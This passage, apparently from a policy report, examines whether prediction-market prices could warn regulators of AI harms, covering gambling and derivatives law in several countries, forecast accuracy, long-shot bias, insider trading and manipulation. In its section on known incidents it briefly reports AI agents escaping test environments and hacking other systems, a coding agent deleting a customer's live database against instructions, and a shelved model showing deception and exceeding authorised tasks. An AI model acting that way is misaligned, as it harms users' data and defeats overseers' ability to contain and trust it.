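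A licensed exchange would still have to convince the Gambling Commission that the market was honest. A British interviewee in IMGL Magazine (2026) said Britain had acted against "novelty markets" whose integrity nobody could ensure. A contract on whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice would probably fail that test, as it would in the US.

Demand for prediction markets may also be lower in Britain than in the US because, as Enright points out, sports betting is already legal throughout Great Britain. But an established betting exchange could offer a contract on AI to its existing customers.

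British operators must check their customers' identities and report suspicious bets to the Gambling Commission, so there would be a record of who placed the bets that moved a price. But the Gambling Act lists the bodies with which the Commission may exchange information, and Parliament wrote that list with police forces, tax authorities and sports bodies in mind. An AI agency would probably receive only a summary unless the government added it to the list.

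Gibraltar, a British territory with a large online gambling industry, has created a third category. The Government of Gibraltar's *Prediction Market Regulations 2026* (2026) make running a prediction market a distinct activity and bar authorities from treating it as betting, gaming or a lottery merely because it has the characteristics of a prediction market. Gibraltar licensed its first operator, Predict Street, in March, as Chepkova reports in *Gibraltar Licenses First Prediction Market Operator in Bid to Attract Sector Growth* (2026). An operator might be able to offer an AI contract lawfully from Gibraltar, close to the EU, but a Gibraltar licence does not entitle it to accept customers in France or Spain.

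### Canada, Australia and Singapore

Since 2017, securities regulators in most Canadian provinces have barred firms from selling individuals binary options with terms of less than 30 days. In 2025, Ontario's securities regulator reached a settlement with the companies behind Polymarket over sales to Ontario residents. A contract on AI incidents over a full quarter would avoid the ban, at least when it opened, but the seller would still need to register as a dealer or obtain an exemption. If a court treated the contract as a bet, the provinces would control it under criminal law, as they do nearly all legal betting. Either way, a federal AI agency would have to ask a provincial body for the trading records.

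Australian law defines derivatives broadly, to include any arrangement whose value depends on the value or amount of "something else" of any kind, so a contract on the number of AI incidents could well qualify. The securities regulator has banned sales of binary options to retail clients since 2021. But in 2025 it was the communications regulator that acted against Polymarket, asking internet providers to block the site as an illegal gambling service. A bookmaker with a state or territory licence might be able to take bets on AI incidents, as some do on elections, but its licensing authority would probably have to approve the subject.

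Singapore is stricter. Its definition of betting covers money staked on whether almost anything will happen, and Singapore Pools is the only legal online betting operator. By January 2025 Singapore had blocked Polymarket. Customers who bet with an unlicensed operator risk a fine of up to S$10,000, six months in prison, or both. An engineer in Singapore who knew of a dangerous fault would therefore have to commit an offence to move the price on an unlicensed site.

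### What a regulator can learn from a market it has banned

A ban may have little effect on prices at Polymarket, which serves its international customers from offshore. France's gambling authority, the ANJ, began looking into the platform in November 2024. After a formal notice, the operator blocked financial transactions from French territory, but users got around the block, for instance by hiding their location with a virtual private network. In June 2026 the site still had 205,057 unique visitors from France, according to the ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). On July 16 the authority ordered French internet providers to block the whole website, partly because its homepage displayed live odds.

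Polymarket has challenged the French order (Dawson, *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator's blocking action*, 2026). In September it was reportedly lobbying European regulators not to treat it as a gambling site (Moon, *Polymarket is reportedly lobbying European nations*, 2026). Lithuania also blocked Polymarket that month, the country's first block of a prediction market, according to *Polymarket blocked in Lithuania* (Mamudi, 2026).

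A market blocked in one country keeps producing prices as long as people elsewhere trade on it, so an AI regulator in Paris could still follow them. On Polymarket she could also follow individual trades, because they settle on a public blockchain, a shared record that anybody can download. Without the operator's permission or a court order, she could see that one account had bought most of the contracts just before a price rise, and whether that account had been right in the past.

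But the official would see account addresses instead of names. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* notes that blockchain platforms let people trade without revealing who they are, and the ANJ found that Polymarket had no system for identifying its French and other European users. The official therefore could not tell whether a buyer was an engineer at an AI company or a casual gambler, and ten accounts making the same bet might belong to one person. A licensed exchange knows its customers' names but has to keep them confidential.

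The ban also makes the price less useful. People who obey it stop trading, including those in France who know the most about French hospitals or French AI companies. Those who continue have a reason to hide their location, so the regulator can't tell how much local knowledge the price reflects. She also has no authority over the contract's wording or settlement, and an offshore operator may ignore her questions.

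It would be somewhat awkward for a French AI regulator to cite a Polymarket price in a safety warning, because this would lend credibility to a website that another French agency has blocked. Publicising an unauthorised site's odds in order to promote illegal gambling can bring a fine of €100,000 in France, but the regulator would not be citing the price for that purpose.

### Reading American prices in Europe

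For now, most of the lawful trading takes place under US rules. CFTC-registered markets listed about 220 contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone, according to Macey and Enriques (2026) in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*. Katten cites an estimate that monthly trading worldwide exceeds $21.4 billion, much of it on US platforms. Prediction markets barely existed in Europe when ESMA published its statement in July, according to Chepkova (2026) in *Europe Has No Licensed Prediction Markets. ESMA Just Raised the Entry Bar*. In September ESMA found that the biggest platforms had no EU authorisation, according to Tupikova (2026) in *ESMA Finds Prediction Markets Rife With Inside Trading and Unauthorised in EU*.

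Some European money may reach these markets indirectly. *Issuers wrap prediction market bets for European clients* (Siponmaa and Bartholomew, 2026) reports that Marex and Otala sell structured notes to European firms that can't trade event contracts themselves. These notes are debt securities whose payout depends on an event contract. If the issuer buys that contract to cover its own risk, the client's opinion affects the US price, but the exchange's records show the issuer as the buyer.

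The first premise, that a lawful price on AI harm can exist, may therefore hold for a European AI regulator only because American law allows the market. If the US Supreme Court or a later CFTC closed it, she would lose the price and could do nothing about it. To find out whose trades had moved the price, she would have to ask the CFTC, probably through a European financial supervisor.

How much she could learn from the American price depends on the harm. The most advanced models are largely the same products on both continents, so a rise in a contract's price because traders suspect a fault in one of them is relevant in Brussels too. A US exchange could also list a contract on incidents in Europe, since the Special Rule is about activities and not places, but its customers would have little reason to study a recruitment tool used only in Poland. If the price of a contract on US court judgments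 rises because American juries have become more generous, the risk to Europeans may not have changed.

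## How well event-contract prices forecast rare events

Event-contract prices have forecast elections and interest-rate decisions well. They have been less accurate when there is little trading or the event is unlikely, and both would usually be true of a contract on a serious AI incident.

### How trading turns scattered knowledge into a price

Suppose the contract on a serious AI incident trades at 4 cents. A hospital technician who has seen a diagnostic system fail twice in a month thinks the true chance is 10%, so she buys, and the price rises. An auditor knows that the supplier has since fixed the fault, so he sells, and the price falls back. The price now reflects some of what each of them knows, though neither has told anyone.

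Traders who stake more move the price of an event contract further. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) gives this as a reason to expect accurate prices. Confident people will presumably risk more, and people who are often wrong lose money and may drop out. A poll counts every answer equally and needs a representative sample. Traders don't have to be representative because they forecast what everybody will do, not what they would do themselves. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, a fifth of the traders in the 2000 election market lived in Iowa, which had 1% of the country's population.

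The process needs traders who know about the diagnostic system, and others willing to take the other side at a reasonable price. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows the offers on Kalshi for a contract on US inflation six days before the official figure came out. A trader betting that prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April 2025 could buy only $33.60 worth at 32 cents. The last trade had been at 28 cents. That four-cent gap is tolerable on a contract worth about 30 cents, but it would be as large as the whole price of the AI contract.

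### Calibration and the Brier score

Researchers call prices calibrated if contracts priced at 15 cents pay out about 15% of the time, and likewise at other prices. They check this by grouping settled contracts by price and counting how many in each group paid out.

The Brier score measures the error of each forecast. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

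Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A price of 15 cents scores 0.0225 if the incident doesn't occur and 0.7225 if it does. Researchers average the scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better.

The average is not very sensitive to how useful a forecaster's warnings are, which is what a regulator cares about. In the earlier example of 1,000 quarters with 20 incidents, a forecaster who puts the chance at zero every quarter scores 0.0200, and one who always puts it at 2% scores 0.0196. A third, who forecasts 12.5% when the alarm from that example sounds and 0.7% when it does not, scores 0.0182. The first forecaster is useless as a source of warnings and the third is quite valuable, but their scores differ by less than 0.002.

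Calibration is also slow to check at low prices. By the usual statistical standards, it would take about 480 independent contracts priced at 2 cents to tell whether such contracts pay out 2% or 4% of the time. An exchange that listed one a quarter would need about 120 years to list that many.

### Elections and interest rates

Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa market with 964 national polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For each poll, they checked whether the poll or the same day's market price was closer to the final vote split between the two main parties. The market was closer 74% of the time, and in every election it beat the polls on forecasts made more than 100 days ahead. It had between 155 and 790 active traders, none of whom could invest more than $500.

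That is a strong result, but forecasting vote shares is a different task from forecasting rare events. The Iowa contracts paid in proportion to each candidate's share of the vote, which was always near 50%. The comparison also used raw polls, which measure how people would vote on the day of the poll, instead of forecasts built from polls.

According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket were both more accurate than every poll-based model in the 2024 national presidential race and had the best scores in every state compared. Kalshi's contracts on individual House of Representatives districts, which traded for only six days, had low volume and poor accuracy. The markets also did badly on control of the House as a whole, where someone who bet according to the FiveThirtyEight model would have earned 32 cents per dollar on Kalshi.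 These results come from a single election year, and an error in the polls usually affects many races at once, so they amount to fewer independent tests than the number of contracts suggests.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) tested how well Kalshi's contracts forecast interest rates, inflation and unemployment. About 150 days before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's interest-rate forecasts had nearly the same average error as those in the New York Fed's survey of professionals. The outcome that Kalshi's traders thought most likely on the day before a meeting had been right every time since 2022. Kalshi's forecasts were also more accurate than the Bloomberg consensus of economists for headline inflation, and roughly as accurate for core inflation and unemployment.

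The paper's evidence on unlikely outcomes is less encouraging. Contracts on extreme interest rates often had little trading, so their last price could be days old. For some of them, the total recorded volume was in single figures. Diercks and colleagues built each forecast outward from the most likely outcome so that stale prices for extreme outcomes would not distort the forecast for likelier ones. This is sensible for forecasting interest rates, but an official watching for a rare incident can't do the same because she needs accurate prices for the unlikely outcomes.

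### Markets built to forecast disease

The closest precedent for a market that warns a public agency is one on influenza. In the 2004–05 season, University of Iowa researchers recruited 61 health workers from the state to trade contracts on how widespread flu would be. Polgreen, Nelson and Neumann suggested in *Use of prediction markets to forecast infectious disease activity* that such prices could inform decisions about treatment, prevention and policy.

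New contracts opened every two weeks, each eight weeks before the week it covered. Each trader started with 100 "flu dollars". A microbiologist who began to see more positive samples could buy shares in "widespread" activity and sell shares in "little or no" activity. After the target week, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official level of flu activity, and contracts on that level paid one flu dollar each. At the end of the season, the organisers converted the flu dollars into educational grants at one dollar each, and the best trader earned $213, according to MDedge's *Market Concepts Used To Predict Flu Activity*.

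*Prediction markets accurately forecast influenza activity* (Medical Xpress, 2006) reports that, by the end of the target week, a market's forecasts of flu activity were at the right level 71% of the time and within one level 93% of the time. Earlier forecasts were less accurate but still beat historical averages up to four weeks ahead. Even two weeks' warning would have been useful, because a hospital could vaccinate staff and prepare for more admissions.

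The flu market had advantages that an AI market would lack. Flu comes every winter, the CDC publishes the level of flu activity every week, and the traders saw patients. Historical averages are also a fairly weak benchmark for the market's forecasts.

More recent flu contracts were tested against a much stronger benchmark. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) studied 16 Polymarket contract groups on US flu hospitalisations between January and May 2026. They compared the prices with FluSight, a CDC project that combines forecasts from many research teams. The combined forecast beat the market on every measure, and so did most of the individual models. Dudley and Magdaleno also mixed the market's forecast with the combined one, and the mixture with the best Brier score gave the market no weight.

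A simple statistical model that used only past case counts forecast measles better than Polymarket did in every month from January to April 2026. Measles should have suited traders better, because there was no expert project to compete with. Traders could also have run the same model themselves and added whatever else they knew.

Some of the errors were elementary. The flu contracts were on cumulative totals, which can't fall, but traders in the first market studied put almost 8% of the probability on totals below the figure already reported. Anyone could have made nearly risk-free money by betting against those totals, but few people did, probably because there was so little to win. About $15,000 to $25,000 changed hands in an average week, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 presidential election.

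The Iowa market and Polymarket were compared against different benchmarks, so their results don't show that small grants work better than real money. They do suggest that who trades matters a great deal. A contract on AI incidents that attracts the general public could easily perform like the measles contracts, especially if engineers at AI companies are barred from trading.

A prediction market in Taiwan covered five diseases in seven areas for 31 weeks. In the target week, its forecasts beat the historical average 84% of the time for the rate of enterovirus infection, but only 44% of the time for confirmed cases of dengue fever. *Using prediction markets of market scoring rule to forecast infectious diseases* attributes the weaker results to laboratory tests, which took about a month to confirm a case. Contracts on AI harm would have the same problem, and confirming that an AI system caused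 a death or a blackout could take much longer.

Even a good disease market can forecast only events that someone has written a contract on. Scientific American's *Bear market for swine flu* reported that the Iowa team opened its swine flu contracts on April 28, 2009, when the outbreak was already all over the news. Traders quickly and correctly judged that it would spread widely without being very deadly. That was a useful forecast of how bad the outbreak would get, but the contracts opened too late to warn anyone that it was coming.

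### Why cheap contracts are the weak point

Contracts on rare events tend to be overpriced. Economists call this the **favourite–longshot bias**, where bets on unlikely outcomes lose more on average than bets on likely ones. The bias has been known at racetracks for decades.

Bürgi and colleagues studied more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that low-priced contracts paid out less often than their prices implied. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers at more than 50 cents made a small profit. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts means they pay out only about 2% of the time.

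The evidence from Polymarket is more mixed. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026. The loss it reports depends on whether the average counts every dollar, every contract or every event equally. An event such as "who will win the election" may contain a separate contract for each candidate.

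| Cheap contracts, held to settlement | Average return |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, 10 cents or less, after fees | Loss of more than 60% |
| Polymarket, below 10 cents, dollars count equally | Loss of 19.3% |
| Polymarket, contracts count equally | Loss of 6.3% |
| Polymarket, events count equally | Gain of 4.1% |
| Polymarket politics, dollars count equally | Loss of 46.2% |
| Polymarket technology, dollars count equally | Loss of 18.9% |
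| Polymarket technology, contracts count equally | Loss of 20.7% |

The 19.3% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. The losses came mostly from events that had many contracts or attracted the most long-shot money. A single contract on AI incidents might therefore be less overpriced than one of 25 contracts on which company will cause the next incident. The technology results are probably the closest comparison for AI, and they show a clear loss only when contracts are weighted equally rather than by dollars.

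These errors are small in percentage points, with the 19.3% loss corresponding to an average error of only 0.23 points in the probability. Errors that small make little difference for most purposes, but an error of a point or two matters to an official who must decide whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 3%.

More trading does not seem to remove the bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it at every level of trading volume on Kalshi, although it was somewhat weaker in 2025. On Polymarket, the cheap contracts that had previously traded the most lost 28.7%, more than those that had traded less.

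If the bias were constant, an official could simply correct for it. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, estimated the corrections from 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. He fitted this curve, in which *p* is the price and *P* is the frequency with which contracts at that price pay out:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Prices are calibrated if the calibration intercept, *a*, is zero and the slope, *b*, is one. If *b* is greater than one, prices are too close to 50%, so cheap contracts cost too much and expensive ones too little. On Kalshi, the average *b* was 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before it. For political contracts more than a month from settlement, it was 1.73.

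If *a* is zero, the official's contract at 15 cents implies a true chance of about 9% with *b* at 1.32, or about 5% with the figure for politics. She doesn't know which correction to use, because nobody has a long enough record for AI incidents. Le also left out prices below 5 cents, where the calculation becomes unstable, so his curve provides no direct evidence about her contract's starting price of 4 cents.

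The regulator can't read a price of 15 cents as a 15% probability. But a jump from 4 cents to 15 would still be informative, because it would raise her estimate several times over under either correction.

### The cost of waiting for a small profit

An overpriced contract should attract sellers, but if it settles in a year, the profit may not be worth the wait.

Suppose the true chance of an incident is 1% and the contract trades at 3 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" at 97 cents. She has a 99% chance of receiving $1, so her expected payout is 99 cents, a gain of 2 cents, or about 2.1%. If a safe government bond pays 4% over the same period, she does better with the bond, so she doesn't trade against the contract's price even though she knows it is three times too high.

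With a true chance *q* and an interest rate *r*, buying "no" beats the bond only if the price is above

1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)

For a 1% chance (*q*) and 4% interest (*r*), buying "no" beats the bond only if the price of "yes" is above 4.8 cents. Buying "yes" beats the bond only if its price is below *q* / (1 + *r*), or just under 1 cent. Between those two prices, a trader who knows the true chance has no reason to buy either side and hold it until settlement.

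If the true chance is 0.1%, the range is about 0.1 to 3.9 cents. A price of 3 cents lies inside both ranges, so the true chance could grow tenfold without giving a well-informed trader a reason to move the price. For an early warning, a price that can stay the same as the danger grows is a worse problem than one that is only too high.

The range shrinks if the contract settles sooner. For a three-month contract on an incident with a 1% chance of happening in that time, the upper limit is about 2 cents. The problem largely disappears if the exchange pays traders the market rate of interest on the money tied up in their positions. Even then, Kalshi's prices moved in whole cents during the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, so a contract there could not have shown a 0.1% chance.

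Lost interest can't fully explain the long-shot bias. Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days before closing, when the interest lost on 97 cents is about a tenth of a cent. Their model instead relies on modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared Polymarket events in which traders could sell long shots with less cash to events in which they couldn't, and found that the bias was, if anything, larger in the first group. The two groups contained different events, so this doesn't prove that cash is irrelevant, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that tied-up cash causes the bias.

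Contracts on rare events may also lack sellers. Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026) notes that people who want to protect themselves against rare events have difficulty finding counterparties. The seller of such a contract earns a few cents most of the time and occasionally loses nearly a dollar, and few people want to take that risk without a good estimate of how often the event happens.

### Contracts on catastrophe

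To benefit from an event contract, a buyer has to survive the event, collect the payout and be able to spend it. Most AI incidents would not prevent this. Even a catastrophe just large enough to count under California's SB 53 would leave the exchange open and the dollar's value intact.

For disasters that would destroy the financial system or kill most people, event-contract prices become less informative as the danger becomes more serious, because buyers are less likely to be able to collect and enjoy the payment. Suppose a contract pays $1 if such a disaster happens. A buyer correctly puts the chance at 5%, but thinks she would have only a one-in-five chance of collecting and enjoying the payment. The contract is then worth 1 cent to her, not 5. If the disaster would kill everyone, the contract is worth nothing to her, however likely she thinks the disaster is.

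Smaller disasters can distort the price in the other direction. A hospital that would lose millions in an AI-related outage may pay 6 cents for a contract with a 4% chance of paying $1, because the money would arrive when the hospital needed it. An official who sees the 6-cent price can't tell whether traders expect more outages or hospitals want more protection.

In a paper first circulated in 2023, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed getting around the problem of collecting by looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, as do people who expect AI to make them rich. Both groups should want to spend now, so real rates would have to rise to persuade them to save. People who bet on disaster this way benefit from the extra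 spending beforehand, so they don't need to collect a payment afterward.

In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

r = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (expected growth × a factor for how much people dislike uneven consumption)

A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to interest rates. Long-term rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect AI to bring either extinction or explosive growth in the next few decades.

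Interest rates are a flawed warning of AI harm because they rise when investors expect AI to be very beneficial as well as when they expect it to be deadly. They also respond to government deficits, central bank policy and ageing populations. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% would be alarming, but it would raise rates by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of these other causes.

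Critics have also questioned whether investors who hold these beliefs have enough money to move the bond market. To profit from the view, an investor must either borrow and spend, which few people will do based on a forecast, or bet against long-term bonds and hope that others come to agree before the disaster. Fear of AI could even lower interest rates if people who worry about losing their jobs save more. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the simple model, this would mean investors had become less worried about extinction or less hopeful about growth, and the release of a better AI model is not an obvious reason for either.

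### Which AI contracts people have traded

Most AI contracts with a visible trading record are about which company has the best model. Accrue, a website that reproduces Polymarket listings, shows $29.0 million of trading on which company would lead at the end of January 2026. The contracts settled according to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. In a tie, the company that came first alphabetically would have won.

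A large trading volume doesn't necessarily mean the price reflects much information. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also makes AI models, did not turn out to be the leader, but $7.5 million of the $29.0 million was traded on whether it would be.

Trading drops sharply for less exciting questions. Trading on which company would have the second-best model at the end of December 2025 came to $2.0 million, according to Accrue. Contracts on how high any model would score by the end of 2026 had attracted only $95,000 by June, according to Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. The whole technology category, which includes AI, made up 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket in the data that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used.

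Danger might affect the prices of ranking contracts indirectly. If a company withdrew its best model after finding a serious fault, the price of its contract would fall. But it would fall just as far if a competitor released a better model, and it would not move at all if the company kept a dangerous model on sale.

The price of a contract on an AI safety bill would forecast what Congress will do, not whether AI will cause harm. It might well jump after a frightening incident, because legislators respond to incidents, but by then the official would have read about the incident. Katten reports that policy contracts have yet to gain much traction, and its example of a pending law is a cryptocurrency bill.

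None of these contracts pays out on harm caused by an AI system. We know of no actively traded contract that does, so we have no track record from which to calculate calibration or a Brier score.

### Whether any price moved before a known incident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Staff at the companies presumably knew before the public did, so a contract's price could in principle have moved before the disclosures. But no known contract would have paid out on such an escape, so there is no price to check. The ranking contracts can't fill this gap, because escaping a test environment does not lower an agent's leaderboard rank.

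The same is true of a spying campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and that it had first noticed the activity in mid-September. For about two months, a fair number of people, including staff at Anthropic and at some of the victims, knew about the campaign while traders did not. A contract on AI-enabled cyberattacks might have moved during that time if anyone had listed one and if those people had been willing to break insider-trading rules. Anthropic also told the authorities before it told the public, so the price would have given them lead time only if it had moved before Anthropic told them.

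In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. He described the loss publicly within days. Event contracts could have given even less warning of this incident, because nobody knew beforehand that the deletion would happen and traders had no private information to act on. At most, the price of a contract on the number of such accidents could have reflected how often coding agents were causing them.

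## Insider trading, manipulation and incentives to cause harm

The people most likely to know about a coming AI incident work for AI developers, the firms that test models, and the insurers that question both. An official may learn something new from the price of an event contract if these people trade on what they know. US law keeps most of them out, so the price may reflect little more than the news. The remaining traders may include some who want to distort the price and a few who could cause the incident themselves.

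### What traders may do with a secret

The main US rule is the CFTC's Rule 180.1, which dates from 2011 and bans fraud in trading swaps, futures and event contracts. Trading on important nonpublic information breaks the rule if the trader breaches a duty of trust or confidence by using it. Passing the information to someone else can also break the rule. But trading with better information than the other side is legal in itself. Macey and Enriques point out that when the CFTC adopted the rule, it said it would not require traders to have equal information.

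Derivatives markets are permissive about trading on private information because businesses use them to act on what they know. White's *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there* gives the example of a cattle rancher who hedges against future beef prices using early calving data that others lack. By the same reasoning, a hospital could probably trade on its own records of how often its AI system fails, but a nurse who copied those records and traded for herself would breach her duty to the hospital.

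In February 2026 the CFTC said in an advisory that two traders disciplined by an exchange had "potentially" violated Rule 180.1. They were probably the two people Kalshi banned at about that time, whom Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes as a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California.

The first criminal case followed in April. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, began helping to plan the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, around December 8, 2025. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account on December 26, then staked about $33,034 on contracts such as one that paid if Maduro was out of power by January 31. US forces seized Maduro on January 3, and Van Dyke allegedly made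 about $409,881.

A judge has put the CFTC's parallel civil case on hold (Law360, *Soldier Must Wait To Argue CFTC Case Over Maduro Trades*). The criminal trial, which was due to open in December, will have to address whether the Maduro contracts were swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). If they were not, the commodities charges could fail, although the wire fraud charge might survive. Prosecutors argue that the contracts "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). That argument would be easier to make for a contract on hospital outages.

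Macey and Enriques cite research by Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir on bets that Maduro would be out of power by January 31. A stake of $38,533, at an average price of 7.4 cents, earned about $485,346 without noticeably moving the price. An official watching only the price would have had no warning, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from insiders through prices.

She might have done better by watching the accounts. As Macey and Enriques say, a new account is conspicuous when it takes a very large position in a cheap contract days before an unannounced event. But she could not have seen who owned the account.

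### Staff at AI companies

OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Fidji Simo, then the company's head of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as probably based on inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on when the company would release GPT-5, Gizmodo reports. Before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 accounts with no earlier activity bet $309,486 on the launch date. All 13 were opened in the 40 hours before the announcement, so even if they all belonged to insiders, their bets would have given less than two days' warning.

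OpenAI had updated its policy to ban such bets before it fired the worker. But Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket partly filled this gap in early 2026 by barring people from trading contracts tied to their employers.

In May 2026, prosecutors also charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, who allegedly used unreleased search rankings to trade 23 contracts and make about $1.2 million. He has asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

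*KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an accusation that outside evaluators of AI models should pay attention to. A company that tests models before release is in much the same position as an auditor, because clients show it their problems on the understanding that it will keep them private.

### Who could have traded on GPT-6.1 Astra

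OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in 2026 shows how few informed people could trade lawfully. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

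Suppose an exchange had listed a contract that paid $1 if OpenAI released the model by October 31, and the contract traded at 80 cents in early September. The middle column below is guesswork because OpenAI has not published a timeline of who learned what.

| Possible trader | When they could have known | Could they lawfully trade? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers and safety staff | As the results came in | No, because they owe OpenAI confidentiality |
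| Executives who made the decision | Before anyone else | No, and they also control the outcome |
| An outside evaluator, if OpenAI used one | During testing | No, if it had signed a confidentiality agreement |
| A friend whom a tester told | Soon after the tester | Generally not, if the friend knew it was a breach |
| A reporter working on the story | Before publication | No, because the information belongs to the newspaper |
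| OpenAI itself | Throughout | Perhaps under Rule 180.1, but an exchange should bar it because it decides the outcome |
| A stranger who overheard staff on a train | By luck | Probably |
| An analyst who noticed missing launch preparations | When the clues became public | Yes |

So until September 28, the lawful price would have depended on the analyst and perhaps the stranger on the train.

An early warning would have been valuable here, because a bad result in a test meant to provoke deception probably would not have triggered an incident report in California. But a fall in price from 80 cents to 40 would have been hard to interpret, since companies delay models for many ordinary reasons. It would also have come while the danger to the public was decreasing, because OpenAI was withholding the model.

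### Whether insiders should be free to trade

Macey and Enriques argue that regulators worry too much about insider trading on prediction markets. Stock markets channel savings into companies, so insider trading there can raise the cost of capital. Event contracts don't finance anything, and all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's US platform were worth less than $500 million. These markets mainly produce information through their prices, and informed traders usually improve it. Macey and Enriques cite the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize market as one that worked as it should, because the winner's price rose from under 2% to well over 70% in the hours before the announcement.

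They would still punish traders who breach a duty, so their proposal would not let an OpenAI tester trade. It would protect the analyst and the hospital from a broader ban on trading by anyone with nonpublic information.

In most markets, prices apparently become only slightly less accurate when insiders stay out. Macey and Enriques rely on a study of Polymarket by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, which attributes the accuracy of its prices to about 3% of accounts, whose owners are skilled at analysing public information. The study identified 967 likely insiders among 1.72 million accounts, and they made up only 0.2% of trading volume. It could have missed many insiders who traded once and were not caught.

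That result is reassuring for elections, where polls and past votes are public, but less so for a hidden fault in an AI model, because skilled outsiders may have nothing to analyse. They could still use public complaints and published tests to forecast a slower trend, such as how often coding agents delete customers' data. Prices set by lawful trading are therefore more likely to warn of a rising rate of incidents than of one particular incident.

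An insider who wants to warn the government also has a better option than trading. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A whistleblower can name the model, describe the fault, hand over test results and answer questions, which gives a regulator more information than a price change of a few cents.

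One advantage of trading is that some people who would never risk their careers by complaining might bet anonymously for money. But regulators can also offer whistleblowers money and anonymity. The CFTC and SEC already pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties in large financial cases.

Trading can discourage people from reporting faults. An engineer who has bought contracts that pay out if an incident occurs loses her stake if she reports the fault and her company fixes it. While she is still buying, she also has a reason to keep the fault secret, because the price will rise once others find out.

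### Pushing the price on purpose

An activist might trade to make an AI incident look more likely, or a developer to make it look less likely. The classic experiments suggest that both would waste their money.

When a manipulator pays too much, better-informed traders can profit by selling to them. In a laboratory market, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) rewarded some traders for achieving a high price regardless of the asset's true value. Prices stayed just as accurate because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade. Rhode and Strumpf (2008) placed large random trades on the Iowa market during the 2000 US presidential election and studied earlier attempts to manipulate election betting. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their previous levels.

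A later study, *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), is less reassuring. The researchers randomly pushed prices in 817 markets on Manifold, which uses play money, and the effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities, such as a published forecast. A contract on AI incidents would probably have few traders, little trading and few such sources.

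The cost of moving a price depends on how many contracts people are offering. The Kalshi inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues examined had 105 contracts on offer at 32 cents. Suppose the AI contract has 105 on offer at every cent from 5 to 14. An activist who buys them all pays:

105 × ($0.05 + $0.06 + … + $0.14) = 105 × $0.95 = $99.75

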